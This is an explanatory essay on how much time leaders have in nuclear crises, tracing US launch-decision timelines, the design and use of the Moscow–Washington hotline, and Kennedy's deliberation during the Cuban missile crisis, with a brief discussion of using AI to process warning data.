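# Deliberate slowdown in nuclear crises: the hotline, time pressure and AI decision tools

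## How much time does a leader have in a nuclear crisis, and where does it go?

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which a government has reason to fear a nuclear attack, or is considering one of its own. Its leader has to judge whether the threat is real and decide how to respond. Decision time is the period from when the leader learns of the threat to the last moment a choice can still take effect. It may range from a few minutes to several weeks, depending on the crisis.

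The shortest times in that range reflect the speed of ballistic missiles. A missile fired from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine nearer the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress. Most published estimates of decision time are for the American president, and three features of the American system explain why they are so low.

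Only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons, a rule known as sole authority. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the rule to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the president. The president need not consult anyone. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

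Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, command posts, communication links, procedures and people that carry warnings to the president and the president's orders to the weapons. The US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the arrangement as "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

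The last is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. The United States keeps several hundred missiles in fixed silos whose locations an enemy knows, so a president who wants to use them during a large attack has to give the order while the enemy's warheads are still in flight. Submarines on patrol don't have this problem. According to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, successive administrations have kept launch on warning as an option but declined to rely on it.

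### One alarm, minute by minute

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades, drew up an unusually detailed public timetable for such an attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). The timetable begins when a Russian missile is launched. Every figure in the table is his estimate.

| Minutes after launch | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
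| 0–1 | Detection | An infrared satellite detects the heat of the rocket engines |
| 1–4 | Assessment | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | Informing the leader | Officers reach the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | Informing the leader | A senior commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | Deliberation | The president decides, while ground radars check the warning (minutes 10–15) |
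| 17–20 | Order | The president proves his or her identity; the Pentagon's war room writes and sends the order |
| 20–22 | Execution | Launch crews check the codes and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Execution | The missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Impact | The first Russian warheads explode |

So the president has seven of the roughly thirty minutes to decide. If the first warheads land at minute 27 and the silos take five minutes to empty, firing has to start by minute 22. The crews need two minutes before that and the war room another two, so the war room needs the order by minute 18. The president needs up to a minute to state the choice and verify their identity, so the decision has to be made by minute 17.

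For a submarine-launched missile that arrives after 15 minutes, the same subtraction puts the deadline for the order at about minute 5, when officers might still be trying to get the president on the line. Blair did not build his timetable for this case, and a real command system would presumably skip steps, but there still seems to be almost no time to deliberate.

Some stages have more slack than others. Detection has almost none left to give up. The satellites already pick up a launch within about a minute, and Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes. (Some newer weapons make matters worse. Stealthy cruise missiles may escape notice entirely, and a hypersonic glider can change course after it separates from its rocket, which leaves the warning teams guessing at its target.)

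Assessment takes longer because the warning teams want evidence from two types of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radar. Analysts also consider whether an attack makes sense given current world events. The radars cannot detect the missiles until about minute 10, so the first confidence report, at minute 4, cannot include radar data.

How sure the teams must be depends on who is under threat. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction requires "unambiguous" warning of an attack on North America, but allows more false reports of shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad so that those warnings go out faster. Operators who handle the regional warnings normally have to take two separate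 actions to release a message, such as pressing the release button twice. The second action is a small deliberate delay, and the site commander may drop it in a crisis or a war, when a mistaken message would do the most harm. Newer rules may have replaced the 2011 text.

Informing the president takes about six minutes, nearly as much time as the president has for the decision. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the alarm normally passes through increasingly senior people before it reaches the president, though in a massive surprise attack officers would bring the president in at once. Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) reports that in exercises and real incidents over the preceding decade, word often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call. That left the president alone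 with the head of Strategic Command, whose briefing might last 30 seconds.

Estimates of how long the president would have to deliberate vary widely. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten minutes. Blair's 2018 article gives six minutes or less, and Ronald Reagan also recalled having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three minutes at best.

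Much of this disagreement may be about when to start counting. In Blair's timetable, the president's seven minutes overlap with the radar check. A president who waited for the radar report at minute 15 before considering retaliation would have two minutes left, which is close to Lewis's figure. A paper on the website of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives a much larger figure, 18 to 28 minutes. That is the most time available for everything before the launch procedure, including detection and briefing, so the president's own share would be smaller. No president has faced an attack of this kind, so all these figures are reconstructions.

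After the president decides to launch, nobody has the job of reconsidering the decision. The war room turns it into a coded message of about 150 characters, which it could send within a minute. The launch crews compare codes to confirm that the order is genuine, but they don't judge whether it is wise. Five two-person crews control each group of 50 silo missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them, so the other six officers could refuse without stopping the launch. No one can recall the missiles after they are launched.

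### Does the president have to decide by minute 17?

A president can legally and physically wait until after Russian warheads land to order retaliation. In Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing at minutes 35 to 40, after the first warheads have landed, and bombers follow hours later. By waiting, the president would lose the use of the silo missiles under attack, but the country could still retaliate, provided that a president or successor survived and could still reach the submarines.

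Chambers and colleagues argue that a president can always wait, and would feel strong pressure to fire the silo missiles only during a massive strike that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* goes further, concluding that deterrence no longer needs a quick launch from the silos because most deployed American weapons are at sea. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons remain. As the Council on Foreign Relations notes, this gives the president more time and lowers the risk of responding to a false alarm, but any nuclear explosion on American soil would itself be a catastrophe.

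Blair thought the freedom to wait counted for little in practice. He described officers "jamming" the president, or pressing for a quick authorisation, and wrote that they still rehearsed this in exercises. He quoted Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, as saying that the military had never accepted the idea of riding out a first wave at the working level. Chambers and colleagues report some change since then. Conference scripts now sound less like an interrogation, and training focuses less on the all-out attack.

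These accounts are compatible because one describes what a president may do and the other describes what the people on the line expect. No one knows which would prevail at minute 16. Fear for the president's own life would probably matter too. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that if the president dies before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor will be very difficult. A president who doubts that the command system will survive therefore has a reason to hurry, however many submarines the country has.

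### When the crisis lasts for days

Chambers and colleagues rank the half-hour attack, which dominates discussion of decision time, as the least likely of the situations in which a president might consider prompt nuclear use. They consider the most likely to be a regional war in which an adversary has already used a nuclear weapon against American forces or an ally. The president would then have hours or a few days, with no fixed deadline.

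With more time, advisers can meet in the National Security Council, go back and forth between what has happened and how to respond, and consult allies. Planners can draft a new option instead of offering the president only those written years earlier. Knight-Boyle also considers the case in which the president raises nuclear use with no attack under way. Kehler said the officer who takes that call should ask what is happening and why they are having the conversation. These questions take time, but they are useful because they make people explain themselves.

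A leader is still under pressure, because the adversary may strike again, the battlefield may get worse, and allies may lose their nerve. The study for Congress therefore identifies two possible errors. A president may order a strike based on a misreading of the situation, or may fail to order one in time to prevent further attacks.

A missile alarm can go off during a long crisis, for example on the fifth day of a confrontation. Warning teams who know that a war is under way will be more willing to believe the alarm and wake the president. Leaders may then have seven minutes to think about it, even if they have had days to think about the wider dispute.

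### Three meanings of "slow"

Saying that nuclear decisions should be slower is too simple, because "slow" can mean at least three things, with very different effects.

Transmission delay is the time spent moving, decoding or translating a message. It was one of the practical problems that led to the Moscow–Washington hotline, the dedicated channel between the two governments. This time can pass without anyone using it to think. In the half-hour attack it is harmful, because the flight time is fixed and two extra minutes spent finding the president leave two fewer for the decision.

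People may also use the time to deliberate, which means weighing evidence, alternatives and consequences before choosing. Of the three, only deliberation improves a decision directly, and having more time doesn't guarantee it. A president who spent an hour in a bunker hearing one recommendation repeated could deliberate less than one who spent three minutes with an adviser willing to ask what else might explain the radar picture.

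Finally, a leader may postpone an act while it is still possible to reverse course. Bombers need about eight hours to fly from their American bases to the edge of a target country, and their crews can turn around on the way. A missile cannot be recalled after launch, so a leader can postpone a missile strike only before ordering it. Postponing gives leaders time to deliberate and may allow them to get better information, but they can waste that time. It also has a downside, which is enormous when it means riding out an attack.

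Proposals to speed things up and proposals to slow them down can both claim to protect the president's judgement. In a 2025 debate that Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reported, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that AI should be allowed to process warning data because each minute spent working out what is happening is a minute lost to the decision. The arithmetic is right, but some of the thinking takes place before the president picks up the phone. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) observes that early warning is already partly automated but still depends on human operators to interpret the data and assess the threat. A faster assessment could give the president more minutes, or it could remove the one person likely to say that the warning makes no sense. That leaves open which stages should run as fast as possible and which should require people to stop and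 think.

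## Was the Moscow–Washington hotline designed to slow leaders down?

The Moscow–Washington hotline opened in 1963 and carried typed messages rather than phone calls. A common explanation for this choice is that the two governments wanted their leaders to think before answering. If so, the hotline would be an early example of deliberate delay and a precedent for building pauses into other crisis tools.

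The two governments built the hotline to save time, and documents from the period only partly support the idea that it was designed to slow leaders down. Written messages give a leader more time to think than a telephone call does, and President Kennedy may have wanted them for that reason, but there is little evidence about his motives.

### A cure for slow messages

People had proposed a hotline before the Cuban missile crisis made one urgent. Simon and Simon (2017) report in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, suggested a direct Moscow–Washington link to American officials in 1958. The United States formally proposed one in April 1962, but the talks stalled.

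During the Cuban missile crisis that October, Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev depended on messages that took hours to get through. Time magazine reported in 1963 that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours. One 3,000-word message from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode, according to Electrospaces' *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a detailed history on a specialist blog, or more than 12, according to Maranzani's *In Case of Emergency* (2013). By the time the White House had a reply ready, Moscow had sent a second, tougher message.

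This was transmission delay. It gave Kennedy's advisers no extra time to consider Khrushchev's offer, because they couldn't read it yet.

After the crisis, the talks moved quickly. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), the Soviet Union accepted a new American proposal on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June. Ten days before the signing, Kennedy said in a speech that a direct link could help to avoid "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings of the other's actions". Announcing the agreement, the White House (1963) said that an age of fast-moving events required "quick, dependable communications". In the agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government promised "prompt delivery" of messages to its leader, but neither promised to wait before replying.

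In a December 1962 working paper quoted by Miller, American officials warned that a mistaken assessment during a crisis might lead to "a rapid and disproportionate response". A quick explanation from the other side could prevent that, so the officials wanted faster communication partly to give leaders more time before they acted.

### What the CIA expected of a telephone

The early plans were for a telephone. Secretary of State Dean Rusk recommended that Kennedy propose one to Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961. CIA analysts had assessed the idea that April, and the agency's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961) described two ways a call might prevent a war.

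One use of the hotline was to report an accident. If a missile or bomber escaped control and headed for the other country, the government responsible could warn the other side. The warning would probably be believed, because a country would be unlikely to start a war by sending a single weapon and announcing it. The threatened country could then put its forces on alert instead of striking first in a panic.

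A call might also help when warning signs were ambiguous, a case the analysts worked through more fully in a draft of the memorandum. The president could tell Khrushchev what had raised American suspicions and that bombers were taking off as a precaution. If Khrushchev had launched an attack that he could still recall, he might call it off. If he hadn't, he would be more likely to read the American alert as defensive. The call could help in these ways even if neither leader trusted the other. Asking Khrushchev whether he was attacking, however, would be useless, since his word would be no assurance.

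The analysts had much less faith in simple reassurance. A leader might be hard to reach and would need an interpreter. He often couldn't explain immediately what his own forces were doing, so he could only say that his intentions were peaceful. The other side would expect to hear exactly that before a surprise attack, as the CIA draft points out. The drafters concluded that each side would probably discount such assurances heavily. The final version is milder and describes winning credibility as difficult "in most circumstances".

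The analysts also thought a direct line could make a crisis worse. Governments under threat often keep their intentions vague so that an opponent won't push too far, and the analysts wrote that this put "a premium on bluffing". One leader might use the line to demand a clarification that the other didn't want to give. They imagined Khrushchev calling to complain whenever an American reconnaissance plane flew near Soviet territory. They also expected trouble with allies, since the leaders of France and West Germany would dislike the two superpowers settling NATO's business between themselves.

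The analysts were concerned that time might run out before the leaders could connect. Neither version of the memorandum suggests that leaders would speak too quickly or lose their tempers, and neither proposes writing as a remedy. The worry about haste and temper later became the standard explanation for using text.

### Why the governments chose text

Shortly after the Soviet Union accepted the proposal, Time reported that the link would probably be a teletype because Kennedy felt that a few heated words over the telephone might lead to war. This is the best contemporary evidence that anyone had this worry, but the magazine paraphrased Kennedy without quoting him or naming a source.

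Later accounts explain the choice of teletype more fully. Simon and Simon write that a telephone seemed likely to increase the risk of war through hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation, while a teletype was a cooler medium. They cite three works published between 1986 and 2003 and the 1963 agreement, in which the two governments gave no reason for the choice. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* gives a similar explanation, also without citing a document from the time that supports it.

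Text also had practical advantages. Leaders speaking by telephone would have depended on interpreters working at speed, while a teletype let each leader write in his own language and let translators at the other end go back over a doubtful word. Both governments would also have an exact record of what each leader had written.

Encryption may have mattered even more. According to Electrospaces, engineers in the 1960s could hardly make voice encryption strong enough for conversations at this level. Text was easier to protect. The two governments could use a commercial cipher machine that a Norwegian company sold for about $1,000, so neither had to reveal its own secret methods.

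Any of these considerations could have led to a text link even if Kennedy had been happy to talk by phone. The *Time* report could still be right, since it seems quite plausible that Kennedy would distrust an angry phone call just after the missile crisis. But the evidence that the hotline was meant to be fast is a signed agreement, a presidential speech and an official announcement, while the evidence that it was meant to be slow is one paraphrase and what people wrote decades later.

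### How long a message took

The equipment caused little delay. Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters, so that messages printed in the sender's language, Russian at the Pentagon and English in Moscow. The cipher machine encrypted each message by combining it with random characters from a tape, and the machine at the other end used an identical tape to recover the text. This method is unbreakable if operators never reuse a tape, so both countries had to keep sending fresh tapes by courier to their embassies.

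The main circuit ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup through Tangier. A Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer each accidentally cut the cable. Operators tested the line every hour with poems, short stories and other harmless texts.

The hotline's teletype could send 66 words per minute. At that rate, Khrushchev's 3,000-word message of 1962 would have taken about 45 minutes to transmit, and the messages actually sent over the hotline were much shorter.

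The officer on duty at the Pentagon then made a quick sight translation, which he could read to the president over a secure line if the matter was urgent. A rough written translation followed, and then an official one prepared with the State Department.

The source notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* let readers follow a single exchange. On the third day of the Six-Day War, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin wrote to President Lyndon Johnson, who replied the same morning.

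| Washington time, 7 June 1967 | Step |
|---|---|
| 8:18 | Soviet operators send Kosygin's message |
| 8:23 | American operators receive it |
| 8:29 | The translator makes a sight translation |
| 8:34 | Johnson receives the message |
| 8:36 | The rough translation is ready |
| 9:20 | The official translation is ready |
| 10:10 | Rusk has a draft reply |
| 10:25–10:45 | Johnson discusses "the wording of some communication" with two advisers |
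| 11:00 | Johnson approves the reply |
| 11:18 | American operators send it |
| 11:25 | Soviet operators receive it |

The exchange took three hours and seven minutes, not counting the translation in Moscow. Operators and translators used about 41 minutes of that. The other two hours and 26 minutes passed after Johnson received the message and before he approved an answer. He presumably had other business that morning, but nothing in the hotline system would have stopped him from answering within a few minutes.

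The same records show that the hotline could have done little in the half-hour missile attack Blair described, because a president who sent a question after the alarm would have had to decide before the answer came back. Blair's timetable gives the president seven minutes to decide. The quickest Soviet message for which these notes give full times, on the evening of 6 June, took eight minutes to reach Johnson from the operators in Moscow.

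### Six days in June 1967

The Six-Day War was the hotline's first serious test. Israel was fighting Egypt, Syria and Jordan, and the two superpowers backed opposite sides. Between 5 and 10 June, Kosygin and Johnson exchanged 19 messages, none longer than 500 words. The Americans also used the link to resend a telegram from Rusk.

Until Kosygin's first message arrived, McNamara, the defence secretary, had thought the line ended at the White House. It ended at the Pentagon, and he had to order a connection to the White House. The Soviets asked more than once whether Johnson was physically at the machine. American operators asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address the premier, were told "Comrade Kosygin", and used it. The Soviet side wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, told this story in the State Department's *Memorandum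 of Conversation*. Written messages could evidently still be misunderstood, though this misunderstanding did no harm.

In his first substantive reply, Johnson reassured Kosygin that he would use all his influence to end the fighting and said he was pleased that Kosygin was doing the same. The next day he complained about Soviet press reports that American forces had taken part in the war, and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". American diplomats had already made the same complaint with little effect. This time, according to Simon and Simon, the Soviet government asked the crews of its own ships in the Mediterranean what they had seen, and the charges disappeared from its media.

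A slow reply also did harm that same day. At 10:02 a.m. Johnson proposed that both governments support a UN resolution calling for a cease-fire and a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin didn't answer for more than eight hours. In the meantime his ambassador at the UN agreed to a cease-fire with no withdrawal, which was worse for the Soviet Union's Arab allies. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have accepted the earlier version. The hotline had delivered Johnson's offer promptly, but Moscow couldn't update its diplomats in New York as quickly. The Soviet foreign ministry eventually resorted to calling them on an open telephone line.

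The exchange of 8 June came closest to what the designers had in mind. After an American ship, the *Liberty*, was torpedoed off the Egyptian coast, Johnson told Kosygin why American aircraft were heading towards it, so that the flights wouldn't look like an intervention in the war. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt. The next day Rusk told senators that the government had used the hotline "for the purpose for which it was invented", according to the transcript in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*. The case resembles the use that the CIA had found most promising in 1961. Johnson was explaining a particular movement that the Soviets could watch for themselves, so they didn't have to trust a general promise of good intentions.

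Two days later Kosygin used the same line to make a threat. Israeli forces were advancing into Syria. He wrote that if they didn't stop in the next few hours, the Soviet Union would act on its own, that this might bring the two powers into a clash leading to "a grave catastrophe", and that the steps it took could include military ones. His threat was the first of six messages that the two leaders exchanged in just over three hours, with these times from the State Department notes:

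| Soviet message sent | Johnson receives it | Johnson approves a reply | Reply sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:48 | 9:05 | 9:30 | 9:39 |
| 9:44 | 10:05 | 10:50 | 10:58 |
| 11:31 | 11:43 | 11:54 | 11:58 |

Johnson and his advisers took 25 minutes over the first reply and used some of the advantages of a written text. Thompson checked the Russian original to make sure the words "including military" were there. The group discussed whether the Soviets were testing them and whether a polite answer would look like backing down. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, recalled that people spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard in such a meeting. Johnson decided on a calm message without a counter-threat.

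Johnson also moved the Sixth Fleet, and Saunders recorded Helms's account of the decision in *Memorandum for the Record*. While Johnson was out of the room, McNamara asked whether to turn the fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course to Moscow immediately. When Johnson came back and heard the idea, he said, "Yes, go ahead and do it", and McNamara gave the order over a secure telephone.

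This makes it harder to claim that the typed link kept the crisis slow. The written American response had to be drafted, discussed and approved, while the military response seems to have taken a short conversation and a phone call. Moscow would have received Johnson's calm words and the submarines' reports of the fleet's movement at about the same time, and the movement was arguably the stronger message.

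The teletype didn't seem to restrain Kosygin much either. His second message left Moscow five minutes after American operators sent Johnson's first reply. Either he answered almost at once, or the two messages crossed.

The tension eased when it became clear that Israel had accepted a cease-fire, which the Americans learned partly by watching the Security Council on television. Simon and Simon mostly credit the level-headed American reaction. Miller adds that Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. The hotline let Johnson send a calm reply soon, but he could also have used it to send an angry one.

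### Using the hotline to apply pressure

Later American presidents used the line for threats of their own. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, President Nixon used it to hurry the Soviet leadership. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, helped draft a hotline message to Moscow, as he put it in his memoirs, "to keep up the pressure". In it, Nixon told the Soviet leadership that "time is of the essence to avoid consequences neither of us want".

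In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. UPI (1979) reported that he sent a sharp message on a Friday and had an answer from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, early on Saturday. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024), a study of Carter's hotline correspondence, reports that he had asked for "a very strong message, with no holds barred". He called the invasion a clear threat to peace and warned that it would damage relations throughout the world. In a letter held in the University of Maryland's digital archive, Brezhnev objected to the message's "immoderate tone" and suggested assessing the situation "more quietly". Carter then said on television that the reply was false.

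If text was meant to keep heated words off the hotline, it failed here. Carter had time to choose his words and deliberately chose harsh ones. Time to deliberate may prevent an impulsive threat, but it won't prevent one that a leader has decided is the right policy.

Carter started all six of his hotline exchanges with Brezhnev, none of them during what Simon and Simon consider a true superpower emergency. The first, in March 1977, was about arms control. The Soviets privately asked him not to use the line that way again. In 1980 his national security adviser cited the earlier non-emergency messages as a precedent for sending another to deter a Soviet intervention in Poland. The CIA's analysts had feared in 1961 that Khrushchev would turn a direct line into "an instrument of pressure", but they hadn't discussed the possibility that American presidents would do the same.

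### From teletype to email and telephone calls

Meanwhile, engineers were removing the remaining transmission delay. Under a 1971 agreement, two satellite circuits replaced the cable as the main route in January 1978. A 1984 agreement added fax machines, which could send a page of maps, photographs or handwriting in seconds. Mikhail Gorbachev used the link in 1986 to send Ronald Reagan a 13-page handwritten letter. The operators switched off the teletype in 1988. Since January 2008, the hotline has been a dedicated computer network. The leaders' messages go by email and arrive almost instantly, while the operators coordinate by chat.

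People still have to translate messages from Moscow, which arrive in Russian. A 1985 presidential directive also required two people to take part in releasing any American message, and the president to approve it explicitly. These requirements are the clearest case of deliberate delay in the hotline's history. Their stated purpose was to prevent someone from sending a message by mistake, and they would do little to make a president reconsider one.

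A 1990 agreement eventually gave leaders a separate telephone line, the Direct Voice Link, between the White House and the Soviet president's office, and Russia renewed it in 1999. According to Electrospaces, the line uses the same satellites as the hotline but is for routine business. Officials usually schedule calls in advance so that interpreters can be present. After the Cold War, leaders increasingly preferred to talk by phone, although George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev still used the hotline during the 1991 Gulf War.

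By agreement, only the written link is for top-level crisis communication, even though the two governments had a secure way for their leaders to speak by the 1990s. This is probably better evidence that they preferred writing than anything from 1963, though the choice could partly reflect habit or the value of a written record.

### When a fast, clear channel does harm

Miller thinks the hotline is worth having and compares it to an insurance policy, but he doesn't assume that faster, clearer communication is always safer. Speed is a problem when the danger is haste, and clarity can be a problem because a vague position sometimes lets a leader back down without admitting it. A hotline exchange also bypasses most of the government, including people who may know something the leader doesn't.

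On 10 June 1967, Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, had lunch with Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official. Moscow had told Sedov to find out informally how the United States would respond if Soviet forces intervened. But the leaders had exchanged their messages that morning, and by lunch the crisis was winding down. Simon and Simon point out that if the exchange had turned hostile, Sedov's report would have arrived too late to warn Moscow of American resolve. Allies can lose out in the same way when two leaders settle a matter without consulting them first.

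Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, object to treating the hotline as a neutral channel. Nuclear planners tend to describe communication as moving information between two points, so they consider a hotline good if it delivers messages accurately and reliably. Taylor and Bean argue that this leaves out how the people at each end interpret a message. Even the decision to use the line, or to ignore it, can be a signal. The 1963 agreement didn't oblige either side to use the link or set out a strict procedure for doing so, and the two governments never fully agreed on what it was for.

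The record of 1967 supports the view that nobody could have predicted from the hotline's equipment how governments would use it. The hotline was working during the three weeks of rising tension before the Six-Day War, but neither government used it. When they later did, the Soviets treated it as one diplomatic tool among many, useful for bargaining and threats as well as reassurance.

Taylor and Bean also worry that officials' preference for text, which they valued because it seems formal and dispassionate, may have shut out useful features of conversation, such as the ability to improvise and build trust quickly. They wonder whether written exchanges will remain practical as missiles get faster and leaders have less time. This part of their argument is more speculative. A conversation through interpreters isn't especially quick either, and Kennedy reportedly feared the spontaneity that Taylor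 and Bean hope would build trust.

One suggestion is to test the question with simulated hotline exchanges, which seems sensible given how little real evidence there is. Governments keep most hotline traffic secret, and the messages researchers have studied in detail come mainly from six days in 1967 and from Carter's correspondence with Brezhnev. The leaders did not have missiles in the air in either case.

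## Did extra time change decisions in past nuclear crises?

The clearest case for extra time is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy had nearly a week to decide on a response, and he chose a milder one than his advisers were planning on the first day. False alarms, by contrast, lasted minutes, and a quick check against a second source of information seems to have helped most.

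### From an air strike to a blockade

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and called his advisers together in secret. According to the introduction to *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, that morning's meeting ended with a plan for the Pentagon to analyse a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while the State Department studied how to act promptly without losing the support of allies. Kennedy then kept to his announced schedule and hosted a formal lunch.

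Over the next few days opinion shifted. McNamara, the defence secretary, was among the first to argue forcefully for an air attack, according to the JFK Library's *13 Days an Insiders Perspective*, but he soon switched to a naval blockade. The air strike still had two problems, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*. The CIA wasn't sure it had found all the missile sites, and had in fact missed some, and a surprise attack would have looked uncomfortably like Pearl Harbor. By 21 October Kennedy had decided that an air strike was too risky. He would use the navy to stop further Soviet weapons from reaching Cuba, and would call this a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war.

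The extra days gave opponents of an air strike a chance to make their case, but they didn't persuade everyone. McNamara recalled in Time that on 21 October one group of advisers still recommended an attack.

Kennedy thought the extra time had mattered in the Cuban missile crisis. In the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962), recorded that December, he said that about 15 people had worked on the decision for five or six days and had often changed their views, because every option had so many disadvantages. He doubted that they would have chosen "as prudently as we finally did" if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours.

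Kennedy had reasons to praise his own deliberation after a success, but his memory can be compared with secret tapes of the meetings. The tapes are unusually candid because hardly anyone in the room except Kennedy knew a recorder was running, as Welch and Blight note in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The first day's work did centre on an air strike, as he later said, but even he could only guess whether he would have ordered one on the Wednesday.

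Kennedy also cited his briefing of members of Congress on Monday, 22 October, when several of them suggested a different course. He thought they would probably have agreed with him if they had spent five days going through the alternatives. This is a useful comparison, roughly between people who had a week to think and people who had an hour, but it is weak evidence because the legislators also had different politics and would not have to answer for the result.

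In 1961, Kennedy's government spent weeks considering the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and still made the wrong decision. Kennedy recalled that his advisers in the executive branch were unanimous "and the advice was wrong". In the 1962 missile crisis, by contrast, his advisers disagreed for long enough to find the weak points in each plan.

### Where the week came from, and what it cost

Kennedy had a week to decide because a U-2 found the missiles early. George, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, points out that the government had been avoiding flights over western Cuba since 10 September, and fortunately set that policy aside before the missiles were ready to fire. If the U-2 had found them a few weeks later, Kennedy might have faced working missiles and had much less time to decide.

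Kennedy's advisers knew that the delay was risky. The National Security Council's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* cover the discussion on 20 October. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported that the chiefs favoured an air strike on the following Tuesday. Rusk asked whether the United States would dare to attack missile sites that were already operational. Taylor answered that leaving the missiles in place was the greater risk. Kennedy observed that a blockade alone, with no action against the sites, would leave about fifty strategic missiles operational by mid-December.

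So each day improved the American plan but also made an eventual attack more dangerous. Nobody at the meeting could know which effect would outweigh the other. Taylor's case for acting at once was reasonable given the information he had.

### Time for Khrushchev

A blockade also gave the other side time. An air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers before Khrushchev could make any decision. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October and put it into force two days later, while Soviet ships were still at sea. Khrushchev could turn them round without anyone firing a shot. In the December interview, Kennedy said the blockade started "at a minimum place", from which he could step up the pressure if it failed.

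Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes what might have followed an air strike on Cuba. Soviet submarines nearby carried nuclear torpedoes, and Soviet ground troops had tactical nuclear weapons. In hindsight these weapons make the blockade look even wiser, but American officials can't have chosen it for that reason, because they did not know how many nuclear weapons were already on the island.

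The best-known story about giving Khrushchev more time comes from Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969). Kennedy recalled that the British ambassador suggested stopping ships 500 miles from Cuba instead of 800, so that Soviet leaders would have a few more hours to think, and that his brother, the president, agreed. Later researchers have doubted that the navy moved the line. The Soviet ships carrying missiles had also turned back before they got near it, so its position may have mattered less than the decision to announce a blockade and wait.

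Critics think Kennedy should have accepted the missiles or at least tried private diplomacy before the blockade, according to Bernstein's summary in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy gave himself six days of secrecy, but Khrushchev learned of the American response at about the same time as the public. A private message on 17 October would have given both leaders time. It would also have let Khrushchev rush to complete the missiles, which is presumably why Kennedy didn't send one.

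The extra time didn't always favour restraint. By Saturday, 27 October, work on the sites was continuing at full speed and a missile had shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing the pilot. In an interview held by WGBH, one of Kennedy's advisers recalled that the hawks were then "in the ascendancy" and saying that the quarantine hadn't worked. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles the next day, in return for American offers to remove missiles from Turkey and not to invade Cuba. If he had taken another week, the group advising Kennedy, which had turned away from an air strike after discussion, might have come to favour one again.

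The slow messages that later led to the hotline only did harm. Kennedy's advisers received two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and, as Miller recounts, had to guess what Moscow wanted when making decisions. Kennedy didn't value delay for its own sake. He credited five days of argument for his best decision, but in the same interview he complained about how long government papers sat on desks and said a president has to hurry them along: "Otherwise you can wait while the world collapses."

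### The summer of 1914

Historians often compare the missile crisis with the outbreak of the First World War, when European governments turned a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a general war. The political scientists Ole Holsti, Richard Brody and Robert North tried to make this comparison systematic in the 1960s.

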